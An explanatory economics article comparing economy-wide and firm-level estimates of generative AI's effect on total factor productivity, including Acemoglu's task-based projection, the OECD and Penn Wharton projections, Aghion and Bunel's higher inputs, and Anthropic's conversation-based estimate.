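# Generative AI and total factor productivity: why economy-wide and firm-level estimates disagree

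## What total factor productivity is and which estimates disagree

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output that an economy or a firm gets from a given amount of labour and capital combined. Economists calculate TFP growth as the output growth that remains after subtracting the part explained by growth in labour and capital. New technology is the best-known reason for TFP to rise, so economists usually debate how much a major invention will raise it.

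The current debate is about generative AI, models that produce text, code, images or other content. Businesses began to use it widely after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, projects that AI will raise US TFP by at most 0.66% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula with different inputs and estimate a gain of 0.68 percentage points every year, about ten times as much. Firm-level studies also disagree: some find large gains at firms that use AI, some find none, and some find that productivity falls at first. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) write in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that published estimates "span orders of magnitude".

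Some of that spread has little to do with AI. The estimates measure different quantities, over different periods and for different technologies, but readers compare them as if they measured the same thing. Simple arithmetic removes this part of the disagreement.

### Labour productivity and TFP

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics defines labour productivity as output per hour worked (*Office of Productivity and Technology*). Many firm datasets don't record hours, so researchers use output per worker instead. Neither measure adjusts for equipment, so either can rise a great deal with no gain in TFP.

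*What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, compares three firms that dig trenches. Alice's firm employs ten people who dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's firm digs the same mile with two people and an excavator, so its labour productivity is five times as high. But the excavator costs as much as eight workers, so the two firms use the same total inputs and have equal TFP. Carlos also has two workers and an excavator, but they dig a mile and a half a day. His firm's TFP is 50% higher than the other two, perhaps because of better scheduling or training, though the reason may be hard to identify. AI could raise a firm's labour productivity without raising its TFP, as the excavator did for Bob, or raise both, as good management did for Carlos, or do some of each.

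The usual way to write this down is a production function:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is TFP. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to capital, often around 0.3. If A rises by 1%, the same machines and workers produce 1% more. In growth rates the formula becomes a sum:

growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1 − α) × growth of L

Subtracting the growth of labour from both sides gives the growth-accounting equation for labour productivity:

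growth of Y/L = growth of A + α × growth of K/L

The last term is the contribution of capital deepening, which is an increase in capital per worker. Suppose α is 0.3, labour productivity grows by 2% in a year and capital per worker grows by 3%. Capital deepening then accounts for 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 percentage points, and TFP grows by 2 − 0.9 = 1.1%. The result depends on α, and at 0.4 the same data would give TFP growth of 0.8%.

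To calculate TFP, the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes competitive markets, in which each input earns what it adds to output, and constant returns to scale, so that doubling all inputs doubles output. It also subtracts improvements in the mix of workers' skills and experience, which would otherwise count as TFP. Because TFP is a remainder, it includes the effects of economies of scale, better management, the movement of resources to better uses, and errors in measuring output or inputs, as well as technology. One such error, which may matter a lot for AI, produces the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips and later rises while firms build up assets that their accounts leave out.

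TFP gains also bring more capital with them. If AI makes workers and machines more productive, firms have a reason to invest, and labour productivity ends up rising by more than TFP did. Suppose capital eventually grows as fast as output. Capital per worker and output per worker then grow at the same rate, and the equation above reduces to

growth of Y/L = growth of A ÷ (1 − α)

With α at 0.3, a 1% gain in TFP becomes a 1.43% gain in labour productivity. Published pairs of estimates fit this fairly well. The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?* has AI adding 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, estimated that current models could add 1.8 points a year to US labour productivity growth. As TIME reported, they used a labour share of 60% to turn this into 1.1 points of TFP. (According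 to *AI Economics* (2026), a personal blog, adjustments narrow the 1.8 to between 0.7 and 1.2.)

Comparing Anthropic's 1.8 directly with Acemoglu's figure therefore overstates the gap by two-thirds, even before any difference in assumptions about AI. That error is worth correcting, but it is small next to the tenfold gap between Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's. The disagreement between those two forecasts is real because both are for TFP over ten years.

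### Levels and growth rates

A level effect is a one-off percentage rise in productivity, while a growth effect is the number of percentage points added to growth each year. Dividing a level effect by the number of years it takes to build up gives the approximate growth effect. Acemoglu's 0.66% is a level effect that builds up over ten years, so it adds about 0.07 percentage points to growth each year. Compounding hardly matters for an effect this small.

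Small differences in annual productivity growth add up over time. Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist, calculated for the Economic Innovation Group in August 2026 that if US productivity growth stayed at 2.2% a year rather than 1.5%, GDP per head would be 7% higher after a decade.

A total TFP gain can mislead badly without its time horizon. Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios to 2030, which they offer as illustrations, not predictions. In the mildest, TFP is 0.7% higher than it would be without AI, almost exactly Acemoglu's total. But the gain takes six years instead of Acemoglu's ten, so the annual rate is 0.12 percentage points, nearly double his. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* converts the totals for the other two scenarios in the same way, from 3.1% to 0.51 points a year and from 13.4% to 2.10 points a year.

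The forecast of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget projections for the US Congress, has been reported in both forms. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, report that the CBO expects AI to add 0.1 points a year to TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector over the coming decade. Fortune (2026) reported the forecast as output 1% higher in 2036 than it would be without AI. The two figures are consistent because nonfarm business is about three-quarters of the economy, which lowers the effect on GDP, but the additional investment raises it again. Dynan and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.5 points a year of TFP growth in that sector would make GDP about 5% larger after ten years, which is the same proportion as in the CBO forecast.

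Forecasters who give an annual figure usually expect the extra growth to stop eventually, though readers may assume it will continue. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example. Productivity grew faster while people were installing light bulbs, and the growth rate fell back once everyone had them, but output per hour stayed permanently higher. Aghion and Bunel expect the same of AI in the production of goods and services, with adoption ceasing to add to growth once the whole economy has adopted it.

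They make an exception for research, arguing that growth could be permanently faster if AI helps people produce new ideas. Other economists doubt this. In the model that Korinek and colleagues use, a one-time increase in research effort raises the long-run stock of ideas but not its long-run growth rate. In all three of their scenarios, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030. Aghion and Bunel do not estimate the effect, which they consider hard to quantify and highly uncertain in its timing.

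### Why a 4% gain at firms is a different kind of number

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, find that AI adoption raises labour productivity at European firms by 4%. This is an increase in the level of productivity, so it can't be compared directly with the annual growth forecasts of 0.07 and 0.68 points. If the gain arrived over five years, it would add about 0.8 points a year to growth at those firms. If it arrived over ten, it would add about 0.4 points a year. Once the full gain had arrived, it would add nothing more to growth.

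It also applies to adopters alone. Firms that do not use AI gain nothing directly, and an economy's average has to include them.

The 4% isn't a TFP gain either. It is the gain in sales per employee, and it falls to 3.4% when the outcome is value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in inputs) per employee. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening, mainly because they find no fall in employment. That inference seems weak to me, because when the number of workers is unchanged, output per worker can't be used to tell a rise in A from a rise in K. If they are right, the TFP gain would be zero, and with α at 0.3, capital per worker would have to rise by about 13% to produce the 4% alone.

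They concede that comparing their result with long-run TFP projections is not straightforward, but describe it as closest to the mid-range ones, such as Aghion and Bunel's 0.7 points a year. The match holds only if adoption takes a particular number of years and reaches a particular share of firms, and neither number is part of their 4% estimate.

### Generative and predictive AI

Most firm data on AI from before late 2022 cover predictive AI, the earlier machine learning that firms use to forecast demand, classify records or inspect products. TechTarget's *Generative AI vs. predictive AI* distinguishes predictive systems, which make predictions, recommendations and decisions, from generative systems, which create content and code. The engineering is less distinct than this suggests, since a generative model works by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text or image. MIT Sloan classes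 generative AI as a newer type of machine learning.

A system that spots faulty parts affects how much a factory throws away, while one that drafts letters and code affects how long office work takes. The two are used in different industries and need different equipment and training, so a productivity gain or loss at a factory in 2018 is weak evidence about the effects of chatbots in 2026.

Many estimates combine generative AI with other kinds of AI. The European data behind the 4% run from 2019 to 2024, and managers answered a survey question about "big data analytics and artificial intelligence" together, which covers both neural networks and the automation of routine office processes. Acemoglu intends the 0.66% to cover all AI, including computer vision. The Congressional Budget Office (2026), by contrast, expects generative AI specifically to speed up productivity growth.

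Predictive AI also complicates the baseline. Projections measure gains relative to an unobserved economy without AI, or without further progress in it. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, point out that the contribution of older machine learning may be fading. If so, generative AI would have to replace that contribution just to keep productivity growth at its past rate, and could raise productivity without visibly changing the trend.

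### The estimates side by side

Economists have estimated AI's effect on productivity in three ways. Some make projections from tasks, estimating how much of the economy's work AI can do and how much cheaper it makes that work, then adding up the savings. Others use past data to compare firms that use AI with similar firms that do not. Still others look in national statistics for a change in productivity growth that AI might explain. Syverson's 2.2%, an example of the third approach, is the growth of US labour productivity since mid-2022 from all causes, and the acceleration began when investment in AI was still small.

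Task-based projections estimate future effects, while the other two approaches measure past ones, which is another reason their results can differ without contradicting each other. The projections themselves also vary widely. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, put the contribution to US TFP growth at up to 0.9 percentage points a year, compared with CBO's 0.1.

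| Source | Estimate | Unit | Horizon or data period | Outcome | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | at most 0.66 | % in total | 10 years | TFP, US | All AI |
| Congressional Budget Office | 0.1 | points a year | 10 years | TFP, US nonfarm business | Generative |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | 0.25–0.6; 0.4–0.9 | points a year | 10 years | TFP; labour productivity | AI in general |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 (range 0.07–1.24) | points a year | 10 years | TFP | AI in general |
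| Filippucci and colleagues | up to 0.9 | points a year | 10 years | TFP, US | AI in general |
| Anthropic, in TIME | 1.8; 1.1 | points a year | 10 years | Labour productivity; TFP, US | Generative |
| Korinek and colleagues | 0.7, 3.1 or 13.4, by scenario | % in total | 6 years, to 2030 | TFP, US | AI for cognitive work |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 4 | %, one-off | 2019–2024 | Sales per employee, EU adopters | Predictive and generative together |
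| Syverson, Economic Innovation Group | 2.2, against 1.5 in the 2010s | % a year | since mid-2022 | Labour productivity, US | None singled out |

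## The case for small economy-wide gains

MIT economist Daron Acemoglu has made the lowest of the well-known projections, a 0.66% gain in total factor productivity over ten years. He was responding to much bigger forecasts, such as a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for a decade. He accepts the experiments behind such forecasts, which found that people finish their work considerably faster with generative AI. But he thinks the tasks it speeds up make up a small part of the economy, so even large savings on them add up to little.

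### Hulten's theorem

Economy-wide estimates based on task-level gains rely on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. To a first approximation, an efficiency gain in one activity raises aggregate TFP by that gain times the activity's share of GDP. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%.

Cheaper bookkeeping also changes prices and moves some bookkeepers to other jobs, but economists can ignore these indirect effects when the change is small. In a competitive economy, workers and capital have already followed wages and prices to where they are worth most. A worker at the margin therefore adds about as much value in one job as in another, so moving a few of them barely changes total output. The indirect effects grow with the square of the change.

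Acemoglu's model economy combines many tasks, and either workers or capital (including software) perform each one. Markets are competitive and doubling all inputs doubles output, so the theorem holds:

TFP gain = GDP share of the tasks that AI changes × average cost saving in those tasks

The formula covers both AI that replaces workers in a task and AI that helps them do it faster, so Acemoglu doesn't need to distinguish the two. He leaves out two other ways AI could raise productivity. AI could make machines better at tasks they already do, but he thinks generative AI mostly affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. It could also create new tasks, whose effects he discusses separately.

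### The four inputs

Acemoglu first estimates that tasks exposed to AI make up 20% of GDP. He uses ratings from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who asked GPT-4 how much of the work AI could do in each of 19,265 tasks from O*NET, a US database of what people do in each occupation. The ratings allowed for software that developers might build on top of language models. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed only if its rating is above 50%. He then combines tasks into occupations, weights these by US wages in 2019–22, and assumes that exposed tasks make up the same share of GDP as of the wage bill.

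Firms won't find it worthwhile to use AI for every task exposed to it. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of the tasks exposed to computer vision, which is software that interprets images. Acemoglu applies the 23% to all exposed tasks, including writing and programming. He concedes that this is "not an innocuous step" and says he had no equivalent estimate for other kinds of AI. The 23% is probably his weakest input. A firm usually has to set up a vision system for one particular job, but it can buy a chatbot by subscription and use it for many, so the profitable share could be a good deal higher for generative AI.

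Acemoglu estimates the cost saving by averaging the results of two experiments. Noy and Zhang (2023) found that people did short professional writing tasks 40% faster with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2023) found that customer service agents worked about 14% faster with an AI assistant. Acemoglu treats the average, 27%, as a saving in labour costs.

Firms also pay for equipment and buildings, so he multiplies by labour's share of costs in the industries that contain the exposed tasks. He calculates this as 53.5% from US national accounts for 2018–22. The rest is multiplication:

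0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, the share of GDP that AI changes

0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144, the average saving in total cost

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, a TFP gain of 0.66%

More optimistic assumptions do not change the result much. Peng and colleagues (2023) found that programmers finished a coding task 56% faster with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and adding their result to the average raises the estimated TFP gain to 0.89%. Rapid falls in the cost of AI could raise the profitable share from 23% to 30%, which would also give about 0.9%. Including the investment that a TFP gain brings, Acemoglu estimates that GDP would rise by 1.16% if capital grows in proportion to output, and by up to 1.56% if there is an investment boom. He doesn't count the extra investment as a gain in welfare, because people have to consume less to pay for it.

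With these inputs, the small share of work affected limits the TFP gain, however well AI does that work. Even if AI did the affected 4.6% of work with no labour cost, the gain would be 0.046 × 0.535, or about 2.5% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel's total is well over twice that, mainly because they assume AI will change many more tasks.

### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is too high, because the experiments tested AI on tasks that suit it. He describes these as easy-to-learn tasks, such as boiling an egg or writing a standard piece of code, which have a reliable measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome. Hard-to-learn tasks lack these features. A doctor looking for the cause of a persistent cough has to consider many interacting facts about the patient, and there is no large set of confirmed diagnoses and cures to train a model on. The model has to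 learn from what doctors usually do, so it will tend to perform like an average doctor.

To divide the 4,089 exposed tasks into the two kinds, his research assistant labelled 500 of them by hand. A machine-learning program then classified the rest, partly from the verbs in their descriptions ("compute" and "transcribe" suggest easy tasks, "diagnose" and "advise" hard ones). Easy tasks made up 72.6% of the total by wages. Nobody had measured the savings on hard tasks, so Acemoglu assumed 7%, half the figure for customer service. With these numbers the calculation becomes

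0.033 × 0.144 + 0.013 × 0.037 ≈ 0.0053

or 0.53% over ten years. The version in the journal *Economic Policy* has both figures, and Acemoglu presents them there as upper limits.

The 7% is a guess, but changing it has little effect on the estimated gain. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the gain would be 0.48%, and if it saved the full 27%, the gain would be 0.66% again.

Acemoglu treats his estimate as an upper bound for two further reasons, which he doesn't quantify. The first is that fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and small firms, which do much of the exposed work, may be slow to start. The 2019 figure predates generative AI, so it is weak evidence now. The second reason is stronger. Firms have to reorganise their work to benefit from a major technology, and he cites research in which the flat early part of the productivity J-curve lasts at least twenty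 years for digital technologies. The evidence so far fits this. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and that its effect on aggregate productivity growth still appears small.

### The Penn Wharton projection

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, used Acemoglu's formula and got more than twice his gain. Its report, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025), projects that generative AI will raise TFP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. The boost to annual growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and fades once most firms have adopted the technology. Annual growth then stays a little under 0.04 points higher than it would be without AI, because the industries most exposed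 to AI also have faster TFP growth and would make up more of the economy.

Arnon keeps the 23% and assumes a similar cost saving, 25%, which later rises to 40%. The main difference is exposure, which he puts at 40% of GDP. Both economists use the ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, but they read them differently. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five bands by how much of the work AI could do: none, up to 50%, 50 to 90%, 90 to 99%, and all of it. They scored these bands 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read the scores as percentages, so he thought AI could do exactly half of each task in the 50-to-90% band, and left that band out. Acemoglu's 20% would then cover only tasks where AI could do at least 90% of the work.

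This objection is strong because it doesn't depend on any view about the future of AI. Using 40% in Acemoglu's calculation, with everything else unchanged, gives a gain of about 1.3%. That is double his figure, but still only about 0.13 points a year, close to the Congressional Budget Office's 0.1.

A study that Arnon cites also casts some doubt on the line between easy and hard tasks. Acemoglu's program gave interviewing credit card applicants only a 10% chance of being an easy task. Yet Jabarian and Henkel (2025) found that when an AI voice agent interviewed job applicants, the number who went on to start jobs rose by 17%.

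### The OECD projection and Baumol's effect

In *Miracle or Myth?*, OECD economists Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief extend Acemoglu's method to individual industries. For each one, they multiply three numbers: a 30% gain on tasks where workers use AI, the share of the industry's tasks that AI could speed up, and the share of firms that will use AI in ten years. They set adoption at 23% or 40%, after looking at how fast electricity, computers and the internet spread.

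Exposure varies widely between industries. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, a later paper by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues that uses the same method, puts it at 50 to 80% of tasks in services such as finance and software, and at roughly 10 to 30% in farming, mining and construction. The low end of each range assumes the language models of 2023, and the high end adds software built on top of them.

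The lowest estimate in *Miracle or Myth?*, 0.25 percentage points a year, adds up to about 2.5% over ten years, nearly four times Acemoglu's total. Roughly half of that difference comes from how the two papers convert saved time into productivity, rather than from their forecasts about AI. Acemoglu multiplies the time that workers save by labour's share of costs. The OECD economists do not, because a worker who finishes sooner also frees up a computer and an office, so they use a 30% gain on tasks done with AI where Acemoglu uses 14.4%. Their approach is reasonable for a law firm, but less so for an oil company, which needs the same number of rigs even if it halves its paperwork.

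Some economy-wide estimates combine the gains from each industry in a model in which industries buy from one another, so cheaper accounting also lowers costs for the manufacturers who pay for it. This raises the total, but a second effect lowers it. The economist William Baumol argued in 1967 that industries with slow productivity growth tend to take up a growing share of the economy, which holds back overall growth.

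An imaginary economy spends half its income on software and half on personal care, and its customers always want the two in the same proportion. AI doubles the productivity of software workers and does nothing for carers. Hulten's formula multiplies software's half share of the economy by the 100% productivity improvement, giving a gain of 50%. But nobody wants twice as much software with the same amount of care, so workers move from software to care until the proportions match again. Software shrinks from half of the economy to a third, with a third of the workers, and total output rises by only 33%. If workers couldn't change industries, there would be no gain, because nobody would want the extra software. If workers can move, though, the formula's answer of 0.5% for a 1% improvement is almost exactly right.

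Something like this happened to American makers of computers and electronics, whose TFP rose by about 800% between 1995 and 2007 while their share of value added fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. The OECD economists expect AI's gains to be concentrated in information technology, finance and professional services. If demand for those services becomes saturated, economic growth will depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", a phrase they take from Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019). They calculate larger gains for AI that works with robots, because manual work would then benefit too.

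The OECD figures have risen since 2024. The 2025 G7 paper projects 0.4 to 1.3 points a year of extra labour productivity growth for the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 for Italy and Japan, which have fewer exposed industries and slower adoption. By the end of that year, *Miracle or Myth?* had a higher range for TFP, 0.3 to 0.9 points a year, according to an abstract quoted by the economics blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), which adds trade between countries, projects that real income per head will grow by an extra 0.1 to 0.95 points a year across OECD and G20 countries. Countries that are slow to adopt AI gain something from cheaper imports but lose competitiveness in the most exposed industries.

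The top of the OECD's TFP range is now above Aghion and Bunel's 0.68, so it is hard to count the OECD's estimate as low. Baumol's effect in the OECD's model still supports the case for small gains, but only slightly. In their May 2026 paper, Filippucci and colleagues find that the effect stays small if customers switch fairly easily between the products of different industries, or if workers and capital can move. It reduces the total gain a lot only when demand and labour markets are both rigid.

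### Objections and Acemoglu's replies

One complaint is that Acemoglu's inputs are out of date, because the experiments behind his 27% saving used models from 2023 or earlier. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeats his calculation with experiments on newer models in consulting, data analysis and management, and with task times that fall by a further 8% a year. Its result is significantly higher than his. Suppose that workers start with a 27% saving and that task times then fall by 8% a year for ten years. The saving would reach 68%, and with his other inputs TFP would rise by 1.7%. That is two and a half times his estimate, but still below the 2.5% that a 100% saving would give. To exceed that limit, better models would have to increase the number of exposed tasks or the share of them that are profitable to do with AI, and they may well do both.

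Another objection is that Acemoglu's estimate omits new tasks, which contributed much of the benefit of electricity and the internet. He agrees that they could bring much bigger gains than he projects. He leaves them out partly because they are hard to measure, but mainly because he thinks the industry is concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data. Asked where new tasks will come from, he said in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, "I don't think we know those yet". He also thinks some could do harm. By his very rough estimate, manipulative social media and advertising, together with cyberattacks and the defences against them, could add 2% to GDP while lowering welfare by the equivalent of 0.72%. It is therefore hard to accept 0.66% as an upper bound, since it limits only the gains from the two channels that he counts.

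He also leaves out faster research, because he doesn't expect large advances of that kind within ten years. Economists disagree about how much faster research would matter. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes Jones's argument that the steps of research that are hard to improve will hold back the rest. It also cites a model by Davidson and colleagues (2026) in which growth can accelerate without limit despite such bottlenecks, if automation advances fast enough.

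Some critics object to using Hulten's theorem because it is an approximation for small changes and AI may cause a large one. For Acemoglu's inputs, this makes almost no difference. A rough calculation without the approximation, keeping his assumption that tasks substitute poorly for one another, gives 0.69% instead of 0.66%. The objection matters once the inputs are several times larger, but dropping the approximation doesn't always raise the estimate. As in the example of software and care, large gains in some tasks are worth less than the formula implies when other tasks lag behind. This argument for small gains would fail if AI could do nearly everything, because few tasks would be left to lag behind.

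In his replies, Acemoglu questions whether AI will get that far. Digital Today reported that he told MIT Technology Review in May 2026 that his view had changed little in two years. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across all cognitive work. He doubts that this is near because he thinks current models perform badly on too many aspects of real jobs. By October he acknowledged that the models had "impressive capabilities", though he called the result "distorted intelligence", in a post that the economist Gans (2026) reprinted in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*.

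Acemoglu's doubts about AI's capabilities have held up worst of his arguments, but the case for small gains does not depend on them. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, citing OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. They still consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because new capabilities take a long time to show up in GDP. Their more reasonable baseline is 4 to 5% a year, which over a decade is far more than Acemoglu's formula allows.

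## The case for larger economy-wide gains

Economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate that AI will add about 0.68 percentage points a year to TFP growth for a decade. They use Acemoglu's formula with higher inputs. Separately, they estimate a gain of 0.8 to 1.3 points a year if AI raises productivity as much as electricity or computers did. Anthropic has since argued for large gains using records of how people use its models. It sells those models, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

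### Higher inputs in the same formula

Aghion and Bunel assume that exposed tasks make up 60% of GDP, that firms can profitably use AI for half of them, that AI saves 40% of the labour cost, and that labour makes up 57% of total cost:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

One estimate puts the rise in TFP at 6.8% over ten years. Each input comes from a range of published figures. Using the lowest figure for every input gives 0.07 percentage points a year, the same as Acemoglu's result, and using the highest gives 1.24.

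They call 0.68 points a year their median estimate, but it is above the middle of their evidence because the 60% is near the top of its range and the 40% is at the very top. Using the midpoint of every range in the formula gives about 0.43 points a year.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Their range | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 18.5–68% | 3.0 | 47% |
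| Share of those that are profitable | 23% | 50% | 23–80% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 27–40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7–12.4% | 10.3 | 100% |

The MIT Stone Center lists the two sets of inputs side by side with their ratios. Because the inputs multiply, the logarithms of their ratios add up to the logarithm of the whole gap, which is 2.33. The exposure ratio is 3.0, and its logarithm is 1.10, so exposure accounts for 1.10 ÷ 2.33, or 47%, of the gap on a log scale.

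Exposure and profitability together account for 80% of the gap between the two estimates. Acemoglu expects AI to change 4.6% of the economy's work in ten years, while Aghion and Bunel expect 30%. They disagree much less about how much AI helps once someone uses it. If Acemoglu kept his 4.6% and accepted Aghion and Bunel's other two inputs, his estimate of the total gain would rise only to about 1%.

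Aghion and Bunel say they kept Acemoglu's figure for labour's share, which was 57% in an early version of his paper, so the difference between the papers on this point isn't a disagreement.

### Which inputs have better evidence

The 60% comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023) at the International Monetary Fund, who classed about that share of US employment as exposed, based on the abilities each occupation requires. Two studies that rated individual tasks found much lower exposure, 19.9% in the United States and 18.5% in advanced countries. A count of exposed jobs includes work that AI can't help with, so 60% is probably too high for a share of tasks. Aghion and Bunel also have to assume that exposed work makes up the same share of GDP as of jobs.

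But 20% looks too low as a limit for the next ten years. Economist Shisham Adhikari calculates that the tasks for which people used Claude, Anthropic's model, in late 2025 accounted for 18 to 20% of US wages. That count includes any task that appears often enough in the data, even if few workers use AI for it. Still, it would be odd if AI could be used for no more work in 2034 than people were already using one company's models for in 2025. Arnon's reading of the task ratings gives 40%, which seems the most defensible of the three figures. Using it would close about 30% of the gap, measured in logarithms, between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's.

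Both sides base their estimates of the profitable share on Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision, the source of Acemoglu's 23%. Svanberg and colleagues also projected how that share would grow if costs fell, and Aghion and Bunel argue that they will. They cite an estimate that computing has become 22% cheaper each year. At that rate, the share would reach about 50% in ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80%.

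Acemoglu's constant 23% is hard to defend for a ten-year forecast. But Aghion and Bunel assume that firms will adopt every profitable use, so their 50% is a forecast of adoption as well as prices, and they offer no evidence on adoption.

Aghion and Bunel get the 40% saving by averaging three experiments. Acemoglu leaves the programming experiment out of his main estimate because its task was very narrow, and uses the 14% gain that customer service agents made in their first month with an AI assistant. Aghion and Bunel include the programming experiment and use the agents' later gain of about 25%. The later gain seems a fair choice for a ten-year forecast, since the agents were clearly still learning after one month.

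### Electricity and computers as precedents

Aghion and Bunel's historical comparison uses none of these inputs. They assume that AI will speed up labour productivity growth by about as much as it sped up during two earlier technological changes. In Europe, labour productivity grew by 1.8% a year in 1899–1913 and by 3.1% a year in 1921–32, when factories were adopting electricity, an increase of 1.3 percentage points. In the United States, it grew by 1.4% a year in 1984–95 and by 2.2% a year in 1996–2007, during the boom in information technology, an increase of 0.8 points.

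Both differences are for labour productivity, so they aren't comparable with 0.68 points of TFP. Lists of forecasts sometimes combine the two measures anyway. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a compilation by the economist Tom Cunningham, gives Aghion and Bunel's estimate as 0.68 to 1.3%. If capital grew in proportion to output and its share of income was 0.3, 0.8 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth would correspond to roughly 0.6 to 0.9 points of TFP growth. The task formula's 0.68 is within that range, so the two methods agree more closely than they appear to in the published figures.

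The agreement is only weak confirmation, because subtracting one period's growth from another's attributes the effects of everything else that changed to the new technology. Aghion and Bunel leave out 1914–20 to exclude the First World War and the rebuilding after it, but Europe's recovery continued after 1920. They also chose two technologies that did produce a boom.

The timing of the gains is even less certain. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity because early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with every machine lined up along one turning shaft. In the 1910s, small electric motors let each machine run independently, so manufacturers could arrange the machines into assembly lines. Aghion and Bunel expect a similar delay for AI and count from the 1990s, when machine learning took over from hand-written rules, which would put the gains at about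 now. Counting from ChatGPT's release would put them in the 2050s.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, draws a different lesson from the same history. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises his argument that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and that electricity, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the computer did not change that rate. Perhaps the economy needed each of them just to keep growing at 2%. If so, AI could add as much to growth as Aghion and Bunel expect, compared with an economy without AI, and the overall growth rate could still hardly change.

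Jones doesn't think the gains will be tiny. In one illustrative calculation, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19% because the work AI doesn't do limits output. Spread over twenty years, that rise would add nearly 0.9 percentage points a year to GDP growth, about thirteen times the annual TFP gain that Acemoglu projects and several times his projected annual GDP gain.

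It is unclear whether AI will affect growth the way earlier technologies did. Jones and Tonetti simulate both possibilities, first by continuing the past pace of automation across private business and then by assuming the much faster pace of the computer industry. They call the results inherently speculative. Baily and colleagues contrast the light bulb with technologies that affect growth for longer, such as the dynamo and the microscope. The microscope is relevant to AI because it helped people make discoveries. Aghion and Bunel similarly compare AI to lenses and calculus. Their estimate of 0.68 leaves out faster discovery, so they say it may be a lower bound.

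They also say it may be too high, because a few very large technology firms could keep new competitors out of AI from the start. These firms already control much of the data and computing power that AI needs. Growth in rich countries slowed sharply after the early 2000s despite smartphones and social networks, and one explanation is that the same firms came to dominate whole industries and discouraged new competitors.

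### Anthropic's estimate from conversations

The experiments behind both sides' estimates tested models from 2023 or earlier on a handful of tasks. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory, uses 100,000 conversations from the Claude website, which are much more recent and varied. Claude read each transcript and estimated how long the work would take a competent professional without AI, and how long the user had spent on it with Claude. By these estimates, the work would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and Claude cut that by about 80%.

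Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET and took the median times for each task. They measured the gain as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two times, so a task that falls from 60 minutes to 12 has a gain of ln 5, or about 1.6. They weighted each gain by the share of working time an occupation spends on the task, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of US wages. They assumed no gain for tasks that didn't appear in the conversations.

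Tamkin and McCrory estimate that if everyone adopted current models over ten years, labour productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points a year and TFP growth by about 1.1 points. Software developers contribute 19% of the labour productivity gain, while restaurants, construction and retail contribute very little. Tamkin and McCrory say this isn't a prediction, because they model neither the pace of adoption nor future improvements in AI.

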